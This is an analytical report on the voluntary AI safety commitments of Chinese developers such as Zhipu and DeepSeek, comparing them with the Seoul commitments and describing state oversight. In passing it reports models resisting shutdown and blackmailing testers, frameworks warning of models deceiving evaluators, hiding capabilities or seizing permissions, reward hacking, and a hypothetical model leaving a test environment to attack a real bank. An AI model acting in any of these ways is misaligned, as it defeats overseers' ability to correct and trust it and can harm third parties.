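# Chinese AI companies' safety commitments and state guidance over them

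## The companies, the state bodies and the two sets of promises

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models, and since 2024 they have made two sets of public promises about the severe risks of these models. On 21 May 2024 Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, joined fifteen companies from other countries in making the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). In December 2024 Zhipu and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the domestic AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) through an industry alliance whose secretariat is a ministry think tank.

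A Chinese developer could promise the British government or a laboratory in California that it will not publish a powerful model before testing how much it helps attackers break into computer networks. Whether that promise is enough depends on who else can decide what happens to the model, and Chinese officials take a close interest in that. AsiaOne (2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, cited a Reuters report that in July 2026 the authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others about possible restrictions on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

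### The developers

Zhipu makes the GLM models and uses the name Z.ai abroad. It is listed in Hong Kong, and Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), a post about its February 2026 model, calls it China's first public AI company. DeepSeek is a private company that grew out of a hedge fund. It became famous with its R1 model in January 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that within weeks its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. Alibaba, the listed e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. It also backs Moonshot, a private Beijing start-up whose Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. MiniMax is a younger developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, and Tencent, the listed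 company behind WeChat, also train their own models, but their consumer businesses are much larger.

None of the seven is a state-owned enterprise, though state funds have bought stakes in some of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis included Baidu and StepFun along with these seven in its 2026 review of nine leading Chinese developers, The Indian Express reported in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

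### The state bodies

Several public bodies deal with these companies, and they do not all answer to the same superior.

| Body | What it does | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Runs industrial policy for technology | A ministry under the State Council, China's cabinet |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Researches policy, tests models, convenes companies | Under MIIT |
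| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) | Issued the December 2024 commitments | A company alliance with CAICT as its secretariat |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content and public generative AI services | A state regulator that doubles as the office of a Communist Party commission |
| TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity | Writes standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework | Wrote the latest framework under CAC supervision |
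| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Represents China abroad on frontier AI risks | A network of existing institutions; its formal tie to the government is unclear |
| Ministry of Commerce | Controls exports of technology | A ministry under the State Council |

The institutional links that matter most for the promises run from MIIT through CAICT to the AIIA. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) even describes the alliance as part of CAICT. CAICT used the same method again in November 2026, when it led twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, in a "Self-Discipline Convention" on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), the convention has eight measures, from security defences to user protection,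 and the founding companies agreed to let industry associations and the public oversee how they develop agents.

The CAC, by contrast, issues binding rules. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to assess the safety of their services, though Singer and colleagues note that these assessments deal mainly with politically sensitive content. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions and similar services, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. SemiAnalysis concluded that China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess a model because of its capabilities.

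The CAC has so far addressed risks of that kind through TC260. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not hurried to write new binding law since its generative AI rules and instead keeps its influence through the committee's yearly updates. TC260 prepared the September 2026 version of the framework under the CAC's supervision, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). That version warns of models that take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do. SemiAnalysis reads it as imposing no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities.

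CnAISDA is the body that a foreign negotiator is most likely to meet. Its founding Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, and presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and others. Britain and the United States built new agencies to test models, while CnAISDA links existing institutions, and the last word of its Chinese name means "network" rather than "association". Singer and colleagues sort its members into three types: universities, above all Tsinghua; research centres with government backing, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; and research groups inside MIIT. The MIIT group includes CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has little record in AI and may be there to coordinate or to represent the interests of industrial development.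 The Shanghai AI Laboratory is also a member.

CnAISDA is centred on Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (the highest honour in computer science), and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public voice, though Singer and colleagues did not find her on its website. CnAISDA's leaders also include Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists them as chair and vice-chair of an AI safety group that first met in March 2026. The group's other vice-chairs come from state security and testing bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

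CnAISDA does not test models itself, but some of its members do. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy have evaluated models for output that the government considers harmful to the national image, and for catastrophic risks such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. AI Frontiers found that in 2025 the association had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs the association, but nobody has publicly specified what it may agree to on the government's behalf.

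### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Whether a given Chinese model qualifies depends a good deal on the test. AKE's *China* (2026), a risk consultancy's note, reports that independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third among all model families on several composite benchmarks in July 2026, behind one model each from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. A month later, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), Zhipu itself claimed that its GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important cybersecurity benchmark.

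A developer releases open weights when it publishes a model's trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model. A developer can instead keep the parameters private and sell access through a website or a programming interface, which lets it monitor users and cut them off. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats openness as a matter of degree, but the step that matters for a safety promise is publishing the weights. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its evaluation of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards. Zhipu acknowledged in August 2026 that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer therefore has to do most of what it promises about such a model's safety before it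 releases the weights.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and no court will enforce as such. A company that breaks it risks its reputation, and perhaps the goodwill of officials. In the Seoul commitments, each company agreed to publish a safety framework describing which severe risks it tests for, where its limits lie and what it does when a model reaches them. These limits, called risk thresholds, are levels of risk or capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might decide that a model reaches the threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, and that it will not publish the weights of any such model. The Seoul signatories also agreed to take advice on their thresholds from trusted actors, "including home governments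 as appropriate", which for Zhipu means the Chinese government.

### Events from May 2024 to November 2026

- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies, Zhipu among them, sign the Seoul commitments.
- July 2024: the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years, adopts the goal of a system to supervise AI safety, as Singer and colleagues recount.
- 9 September 2024: TC260 releases the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) summarises.
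- December 2024: seventeen Chinese companies sign the December 2024 commitments.
- February 2025: CnAISDA makes its first appearance in Paris.
- 26 July 2025: companies restate and slightly extend the December text as the seven-point China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the 2025 framework), without DeepSeek, according to AI Frontiers.
- September 2025: TC260 issues version 2.0 of its framework, which Sheehan and Singer (2025) discuss in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.
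- Autumn 2025: a revision of the Cybersecurity Law brings in a clause on AI, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) notes.
- 13–15 May 2026: US President Donald Trump visits China, and he and Xi agree to open a dialogue on AI between their governments, which Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) expects to end a two-year freeze.
- July 2026: the authorities start building a safety benchmark for AI models, as Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.
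- July 2026: 29 countries sign up as founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization with its seat in Shanghai, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.
- 14 August 2026: Zhipu announces GLM-5.3 but holds back its weights, which it publishes later.
- 14 September 2026: TC260's framework reaches version 3.0.
- Late September 2026: Trump and Xi agree on a channel for AI safety, as CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
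- 16 October 2026: the Ministry of Commerce proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of models above certain performance thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).
- 4 November 2026: CAICT and its partners issue the convention on AI agents.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by the account of US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xi also called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

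### Three views of the signature

There are three views on whether companies in this position can be parties to an agreement on frontier models. The first is that they can commit in their own right, as businesses that write their own safety policies and can answer for them. The second is that they act for the state, so a promise from Zhipu or Alibaba is worth only as much as the government's willingness to let the company keep it. The third is that state guidance could make the promises hold. State guidance is the mix of law, licensing, funding, consultation and informal instruction that Chinese authorities use to steer a company without owning it outright. On this view, officials in Beijing can press a developer to keep its word in ways that a foreign government cannot.

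## What the Seoul and Chinese commitments say

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to give up a model altogether if they could not contain its risks. The December 2024 commitments and the 2025 framework resemble the Seoul text in many other places, but they do not include this promise.

### The Seoul text

The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models. They consist of a list of good practices and eight numbered paragraphs, the first four of which describe how a company handles a dangerous model. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

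Under paragraph I, the company assesses a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse.

Under Paragraph II, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate measures, then checks whether a model has reached them and how close it is. It has to explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It may define them by the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. According to a note at the end, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a promise to avoid "unacceptable harm" would not be enough.

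Under paragraph III, the company explains how it will choose and apply safeguards, such as changing how the model behaves and protecting unreleased weights from theft. Under paragraph IV, if a model reaches the threshold anyway, the company may continue developing and deploying it only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government put this promise near the top of its press release and noted that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had also made it.

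In the other four paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving their methods (V) and to assign people and money to the work (VI). They promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments (VII), except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in judging the risks (VIII).

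Each company was to publish its safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The text sets no other deadline and no schedule for later progress reports. A company that changes its approach must publish an update explaining why, but it can choose when.

The companies kept a lot of discretion. Each sets its own thresholds, assesses its own residual risk and may revise its approach as the science develops. Their home governments, those of the countries where they are headquartered, also have a role. A company should consider its home government's evaluations where appropriate, and it should share details it cannot publish with trusted actors, including that government. For Zhipu, this could mean that officials in Beijing see test results that the British and South Korean governments have no stated right to see. A company's thresholds should also align with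 any relevant international agreement its home government has joined. If China joined a treaty that set a limit on AI-enabled cyberattacks, Zhipu would be expected to adjust its own threshold to match.

### The six commitments of December 2024

CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), records that the think tank did the research and drafting for the December text. The English version in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) has six points:

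1. **Safety teams and risk baselines.** A company puts a named leader in charge of safety and sets up a specialist team. It defines "realistic safety risk baselines", manages risk from development through to deployment, and takes appropriate safety measures when it makes a model open source.
2. **Model testing.** Specialists red-team each model before its release or update, which means that they attack it deliberately to find its weaknesses. For large models the company concentrates on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
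3. **Data security.** The company guards its training data against poisoning, where somebody slips in false or malicious material. It encrypts operational data and controls access to business secrets and users' files.
4. **Infrastructure security.** The company monitors the hardware and software on which its systems run, tests them for ways in, and prepares for emergencies.
5. **Transparency.** The company discloses its safety measures and explains what a model can do, where it is suitable and where it falls short. It warns the public of risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means.
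6. **Frontier research.** The company studies the risks of new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in embodied intelligence, which means AI that controls robots and other physical machines. It shares its findings with the public.

The "baseline" in the first point is the closest equivalent to a Seoul threshold. Companies set both for themselves, but under the Seoul commitments they must also define the risk they will not tolerate and plan what to do when a model reaches that level of risk. The December text does not cover what happens when a model falls short of the baseline. It also does not limit baselines to severe risks, so a company could meet the first point with a baseline for offensive language or leaks of personal data.

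CAICT has also used "baseline" in a stricter sense. Its 2026 research report advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's safety framework as an example. It says the framework has "safety baseline requirements" (安全基线要求) under which OpenAI deploys only models of medium risk or lower. A baseline of that kind would work like a threshold. But the report came later and is only advice, so no company accepted it by signing the commitments in December 2024.

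In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, compared the two texts a month after the Chinese companies signed. He concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly, because they share promises, some in identical language. The shared promises he cited cover red-teaming, disclosure of what models can and cannot do, and company structures for safety. He also found that the Chinese companies promised more on data and infrastructure security and on the release of open-source models, an area where Chinese developers compete especially well.

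The Chinese commitments most resemble the less demanding parts of the Seoul text. Before the numbered paragraphs, the Seoul text has signatories affirm a list of current good practices that includes red-teaming, cybersecurity, public reports on capabilities and limitations, research on risks to society, and the use of AI to address great challenges. Most of these have a close counterpart in the Chinese text, but there is hardly any counterpart to the procedure in paragraphs II to IV, which runs from setting risk thresholds to halting work.

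Even the red-teaming promises differ in what testers look for. At Seoul, the companies promised to look for "severe and novel threats". The Chinese companies agreed to concentrate on ordinary commercial and public fields, where the main worry is that a model gives a patient or a borrower a wrong answer. A company can also test whether its model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the Chinese commitment does not require it.

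Singer suggests that the red lines are missing because the Chinese government wants AI to lift the economy and wants to show that it will not overregulate, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies damaged confidence. By this reasoning, limits that might force a company to shelve a product would have undermined that effort. The explanation is plausible, but he does not support it with an account of the drafting. CAICT may also have wanted a text that a wide range of companies could sign, including many that do not train frontier models.

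### What changed in July 2025

CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, who is also secretary-general of the AIIA, led the release of the 2025 framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) includes the text in Chinese and English, along with CAICT's account of the event. The first five commitments are almost unchanged, the sixth is different, and the seventh is new.

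Under the seventh commitment, participants join international discussions on AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and controlling risks. The commitment also covers science education and skills training, to narrow the gap between people and countries that have access to AI and those that do not. A foreign laboratory could cite this commitment when it asks a Chinese developer to compare test results, though the text doesn't specify which results to share or with whom.

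In a new line in the sixth commitment, participants promise to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI systems in frontier fields, and to guard against abuse in high-risk situations (高危场景). Neither "frontier fields" nor "high-risk situations" is defined. Still, this line is the closest the Chinese commitments come to addressing the severe risks in the Seoul text, and CAICT presented the prevention of frontier risks as one of the two main additions.

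The July version of the same commitment also drops the December line on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied intelligence, along with the words on bias and discrimination. The July text in Chinese does not mention agents, robots or uncontrollable behaviour in any of its seven commitments, so a faulty translation does not explain the change. CAICT's announcement lists the additions but does not mention the cut.

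The two lines concern different dangers. Abuse (滥用) is something a person does with a model, such as using it to write malicious software. An agent with "uncontrollable elements" might cause harm nobody intended, for instance by ignoring an instruction to stop. In July 2025 the drafters strengthened the wording on abuse and removed the only explicit reference to loss of control. They may have thought that the general promise of risk management in the first commitment already covered loss of control. CAICT remained interested in the subject, and its January 2026 report discusses experiments in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted being shut down or tried to blackmail testers.

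The English and Chinese versions of the July text also address somewhat different audiences. In the English version, self-discipline is a foundation for gaining the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese version refers to 社会信任, the trust of society. The first audience in Shanghai was partly foreign and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophic risks from AI.

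### Whether companies signed a second time

Elmgren, Singer and Guest reported in AI Frontiers that some companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If DeepSeek had signed in December and then refused a slightly stronger text seven months later, that would be a bad sign for the commitments as a whole. A reader of their article objected that there had been no second round for DeepSeek to miss, because the framework was the AIIA's plan for its next work and companies could not yet have signed it.

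CAICT's own publications give no sign that companies signed the 2025 framework. The parties making the promises in the framework are "members" of CnAISDA, with CAICT in the lead, and it ends without a list of companies. CAICT names Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development as joining it in the release, and none of these is a company. Six months later, CAICT counted 22 companies that had signed the December 2024 commitments and 18 that had published accounts of their practices under its six headings. For the 2025 framework, it wrote only that it had led the release and gave no number of signatures.

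The framework is written as a set of promises in the first person plural and calls itself a code of conduct, which makes the reader's description of it as a work plan less convincing. CAICT announced that it would work with "the signing companies" (签署企业) to put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing. It could only have meant the companies that had signed the December text, so it seems to have expected them to follow the new version without signing again.

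The published record shows no second round of signing and no request for one, so DeepSeek's absence is not evidence that it had backed away. No developer has signed the framework's new lines on misuse and international cooperation, so an official or journalist who wanted to hold Alibaba to them would first have to show that Alibaba had accepted them.

### Who signed

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the Seoul commitments. According to Singer, the organisers had approached others before the summit, and their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest. In January 2025 he hoped more of them would join at the Paris summit, and he saw the December text as a possible first step. China had done something similar in 2023, launching its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first international AI safety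 summit.

MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February that the British government had added two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, to the list, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI, bringing the total to twenty. 01.AI is an open-source developer founded by Kai-Fu Lee. The original deadline for a safety framework was the summit, which opened three days later, and the text sets no separate deadline for late joiners. CAICT also gave the total as twenty for September 2025, and the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows no changes after 7 February.

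A much wider group signed the December text. AGORA's copy lists the first seventeen signatories by their registered names, some of which are hard to recognise in translation, such as Shanghai Xiyu (MiniMax) and "Beijing DeepQuest" (DeepSeek). The large technology groups on the list are Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant, and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud subsidiary Volcano Engine. The younger model developers are DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and the security company 360, which are older AI and software businesses, also signed.

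The remaining two, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary, are state-owned, however independent Zhipu or DeepSeek may be.

Five more companies had signed by January 2026, when CAICT gave the total as 22 but did not name the new signatories. Moonshot, StepFun and Xiaomi were not among the first seventeen, though any of them may have signed since. SemiAnalysis counted Moonshot and StepFun among China's nine leading developers in 2026, and Xiaomi later joined the convention on AI agents.

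Of the nine developers that SemiAnalysis reviewed, only Zhipu and MiniMax are on the Seoul list. The other seven (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun) never made the Seoul promise to halt. All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list were also among the first to sign the December text, so they are the only Chinese companies to have made both sets of promises.

### The three texts side by side

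| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | December 2024 commitments | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | The company sets thresholds for intolerable severe risk, explains them and gives examples | The company sets its own "risk baselines" | As in December 2024 |
| **Duty to halt** | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | None | None |
| **Outside testing** | External red-teaming; the company considers results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate" | None; specialists red-team the model, but they need not be independent | None in the text; CAICT plans some testing |
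| **Publication** | A safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, then public information on how the company carries out its promises, with exceptions | Safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks; no deadline | As in December 2024, plus the sharing of experience internationally |
| **Open-weight release** | No separate rule; the halt on deployment would presumably apply | "Appropriate" safety measures | As in December 2024 |
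| **Enforcement** | None; voluntary | None; industry "self-regulation" with oversight by "all stakeholders" | None; CAICT promotes it |

None of the three texts names anyone who could investigate a complaint or punish a breach. CAICT has suggested that testing, through the industry commitments or with third parties, could establish whether companies' disclosures are true, but in January 2026 it still described this as something for the industry to do later.

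### A model that can break into networks

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A Beijing developer has signed both the Seoul and the December 2024 commitments. A week before it plans to publish a new model's weights, its testers have the model attack a replica of a bank's network that has up-to-date software and a team of defenders. The model breaks in within a day without human help.

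Under the Seoul commitments, the developer should already have published a safety framework with a threshold for cyberattacks. Suppose that threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided, which the model has. The developer then has to work out which safeguards would bring the risk back down. It could train the model to refuse requests for attacks, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove that training. It might instead keep the weights on its own servers, protect them from theft, check who its customers are and watch for signs of an attack. If it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, it may sell access to the model. Otherwise, it must not release the model or develop it further.

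Either way, the developer must tell the public how it applied its framework, but it may leave out methods of attack. It should share the sensitive details with trusted actors where appropriate, and the text most clearly points to the Chinese government as one of them.

The developer still has several ways to avoid stopping. It could have written a narrower threshold from the start, such as one covering only attacks on power stations. It could revise its framework after the test and publish its reasons. It could also argue that its model is not a frontier model. If the best American models can already break into better-defended networks, a Chinese developer a few months behind might claim that the Seoul commitments do not apply, even though its own model could do serious damage. If the developer never published a framework, it has broken its promise to do so, but there is no fixed threshold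 to show that it should have stopped.

Under the December 2024 commitments alone, the developer might never have run the test, since breaking into other people's networks isn't one of the fields it promised to focus on. Once it has the result, its safety team should assess the risk, and the company should follow its own process for reducing it, take "appropriate" measures before making the model open source, and tell the public about the danger. The fourth commitment helps little because it covers protecting the developer's own infrastructure from intruders, not protecting anyone else's from the model.

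The developer could then train the model to refuse hacking requests, put a warning in the documentation and publish the weights on schedule. No sentence in the December text forbids the release. A critic could argue that withholding the weights is the only appropriate measure for such a model. That reading is reasonable, and a ministry official who shared it might well prevent the release.

The critic would have a better argument under the 2025 framework. A bank's network clearly counts as a "high-risk scenario", and a developer that publishes the weights of a model able to break into one has done little to prevent abuse. The seventh commitment would also be a reason to warn foreign developers about what the test revealed. The developer could answer that it never signed this version, and that even if it had, promising to prevent abuse does not commit it to withholding a model.

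If the model had instead left the replica during the test and attacked a real bank without being told to, the new line on misuse would not apply, because nobody would have misused the model. The December 2024 line on "uncontrollable elements" would apply, but it commits the developer only to studying the problem.

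## The view that the companies can commit in their own right

By January 2025 the American and Chinese presidents had agreed on little about advanced AI except that a human should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Singer proposed that companies act while their governments were still struggling to negotiate. If other Chinese developers joined the Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks alongside their Western counterparts, he argued, the companies could provide "temporary scaffolding" until their governments agreed on something permanent. He wanted developers in both countries to settle on minimum precautions against the worst risks, but he did not mean these to replace regulation.

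The organisers of the Seoul commitments had acted on a similar idea when they approached Chinese companies directly. They realised that the commitments would need support from developers in the world's second AI power.

The argument starts from the fact that a developer's own staff decide what to train, which tests to run and when a model is ready. In the summer of 2026, for instance, Zhipu put its GLM-5.3-Flash model on two platforms for programmers under the name Ox-Alpha before announcing it. According to Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the model processed more than 62 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, in six days. A company that can run a trial on that scale can also test a model for dangerous skills beforehand, and can promise a foreign company that it will.

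Companies that sell abroad also have a motive to keep their safety promises, because they need foreign customers to trust them and could lose business if they broke one. Singer found that most of the companies building powerful generative models had signed one of the two similar texts, which shows some willingness to commit.

If all of this is right, companies can start cooperating while diplomacy is stalled. Zhipu and an American laboratory could agree, without a treaty, to run the same cyberattack tests before each release and exchange the results. Chinese officials might overrule Zhipu later, but the tests it had already run would still have been useful.

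The governments have acted since Singer wrote, though slowly. In December 2026, Kanchwala reported in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that the status of the governments' new dialogue on AI risks, and of their system for notifying each other of incidents, was unclear.

### Foreign customers and the stock market

The commercial motive is the easiest part of the argument to check, because Zhipu and MiniMax are now listed in Hong Kong. Zhipu raised about HK$4.35 billion when it listed on 8 January 2026. Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised Zhipu, described the company as the world's first large-model developer to go public.

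Zhipu is a listed company, so it has to describe its main risks in a prospectus and report to shareholders every half-year. Outsiders can therefore learn things about it that a private company such as DeepSeek need not disclose. But Zhipu owes these duties to investors. The GitHub user saranormous, who posted an unofficial English copy of the prospectus, summarises the three most significant risks as competition and rapid technical change, dependence on other companies' computing infrastructure, and new Chinese rules on AI. All three are threats to Zhipu's business, and they do not include the danger that somebody uses a GLM model to attack a hospital.

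When it listed, Zhipu still earned most of its revenue in China. CGTN (2026), the international arm of the state broadcaster, put the overseas share at 11.6% for the first half of 2025, including 11.1%, or 17.9 million yuan, from Southeast Asia. These percentages seem to be shares of only what Zhipu earned by installing models on customers' own machines, because 17.9 million yuan is 11.1% of that revenue but about 9% of the total Zhipu reported for those months.

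Zhipu's business has since shifted to the online platform and programming interface through which customers pay to use its models. These brought in 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 15.2% a year earlier, while total revenue rose fivefold to 954 million yuan. The breakdown by service does not show how much of this money came from abroad. However, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which draws on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories in general. Chinese customers will pay for video generation but spend little on text models.

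These foreign sales give companies a reason to keep some distance from the state. Graylin and colleagues write that central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, and that companies planning to expand abroad often resist because they know state ownership can count against them there. This resistance is some of the best evidence that the companies have their own interests and sometimes act on them.

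It is less clear that foreign customers would reward the promises that matter here. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO* reports that Zhipu has offices in Britain, Singapore, Malaysia and the Middle East, and "innovation centres" in Southeast Asia. The company also leads an alliance to build national AI infrastructure with ten Southeast Asian countries and ten others in China's Belt and Road programme. A government that buys such a system wants control over it, and probably cares about price and the security of its data. It may never ask whether Zhipu would shelve a model that was too good at breaking into computer networks.

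Shareholders may even prefer that it didn't. The Standard (2026) reported that Zhipu's market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion in June 2026 after the company released GLM-5.2, though the shares had lost nearly half their value by late August. In its interim results, Zhipu tells investors that every sharp rise in revenue came after an improvement in its models. It also advertises a higher cybersecurity score than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and third place on a test of exploiting software flaws. The thresholds it describes are technical hurdles that a model must clear before Zhipu can sell it for more valuable work, not limits on risk. The last threshold leads to "Autonomous AI", which would pursue long-term objectives without human supervision.

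Zhipu lost about 2.07 billion yuan in the same half-year, more than twice its revenue. A company in that position would find it expensive to withhold its best model, which weakens the idea that commercial interest will make a developer cautious. The same objection applies to American laboratories, which also lose money and seek investors.

### What company leaders say about frontier risk

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, gave the UK government a statement for the Seoul announcement. He wrote that advanced AI brought "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety" and called for robust measures to align AI systems with human values. He did not name any specific risk or mention the promise to halt.

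In an internal memo of July 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued instead that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technical barriers, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. This is a serious position that many people outside China share, because when more researchers can inspect a model, more of them can find its flaws and build defences. But it is hard to reconcile with a promise that may require a company to keep a model's weights private. Tang also wrote that Zhipu's founding principle was that AI should serve national strategic purposes, which fits badly with the idea of a company that commits purely on its own account. He said that over the next two years Zhipu would work on autonomous agents and models that train themselves.

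In September, the Korean OhmyNews column *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* quoted Tang as saying that until models reach true artificial general intelligence, the safety that people discuss may still be a low-level problem. The quote is second-hand and translated, so it is weak evidence of his view. If Tang meant it as it reads, he was putting off the question that Zhipu promised at Seoul to answer for each frontier model it builds.

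Graylin and colleagues heard accounts in Shanghai that were closer to Tang's view than to Zhang's. Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with government rules and gave little priority to the risk of losing control of an AI system. Several people blamed American limits on chip exports, arguing that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports a similar explanation from industry observers, who said that many Chinese laboratories lacked the computing power for extensive safety training and had concentrated on capability. The explanation is convenient for the companies but plausible, and a foreign partner could test it by offering computing time only for evaluations.

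Some Chinese companies show signs of more technical interest in safety. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance, efforts to curb offensive cyber use of Moonshot's Kimi, and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on a task without doing what its developers intended. An earlier Concordia AI brief noted that thirteen Chinese companies had signed a set of AIIA-led commitments on agent safety. Problems such as reward hacking also make products less reliable, so a developer has good reason to work on them even if it never thinks about catastrophe.

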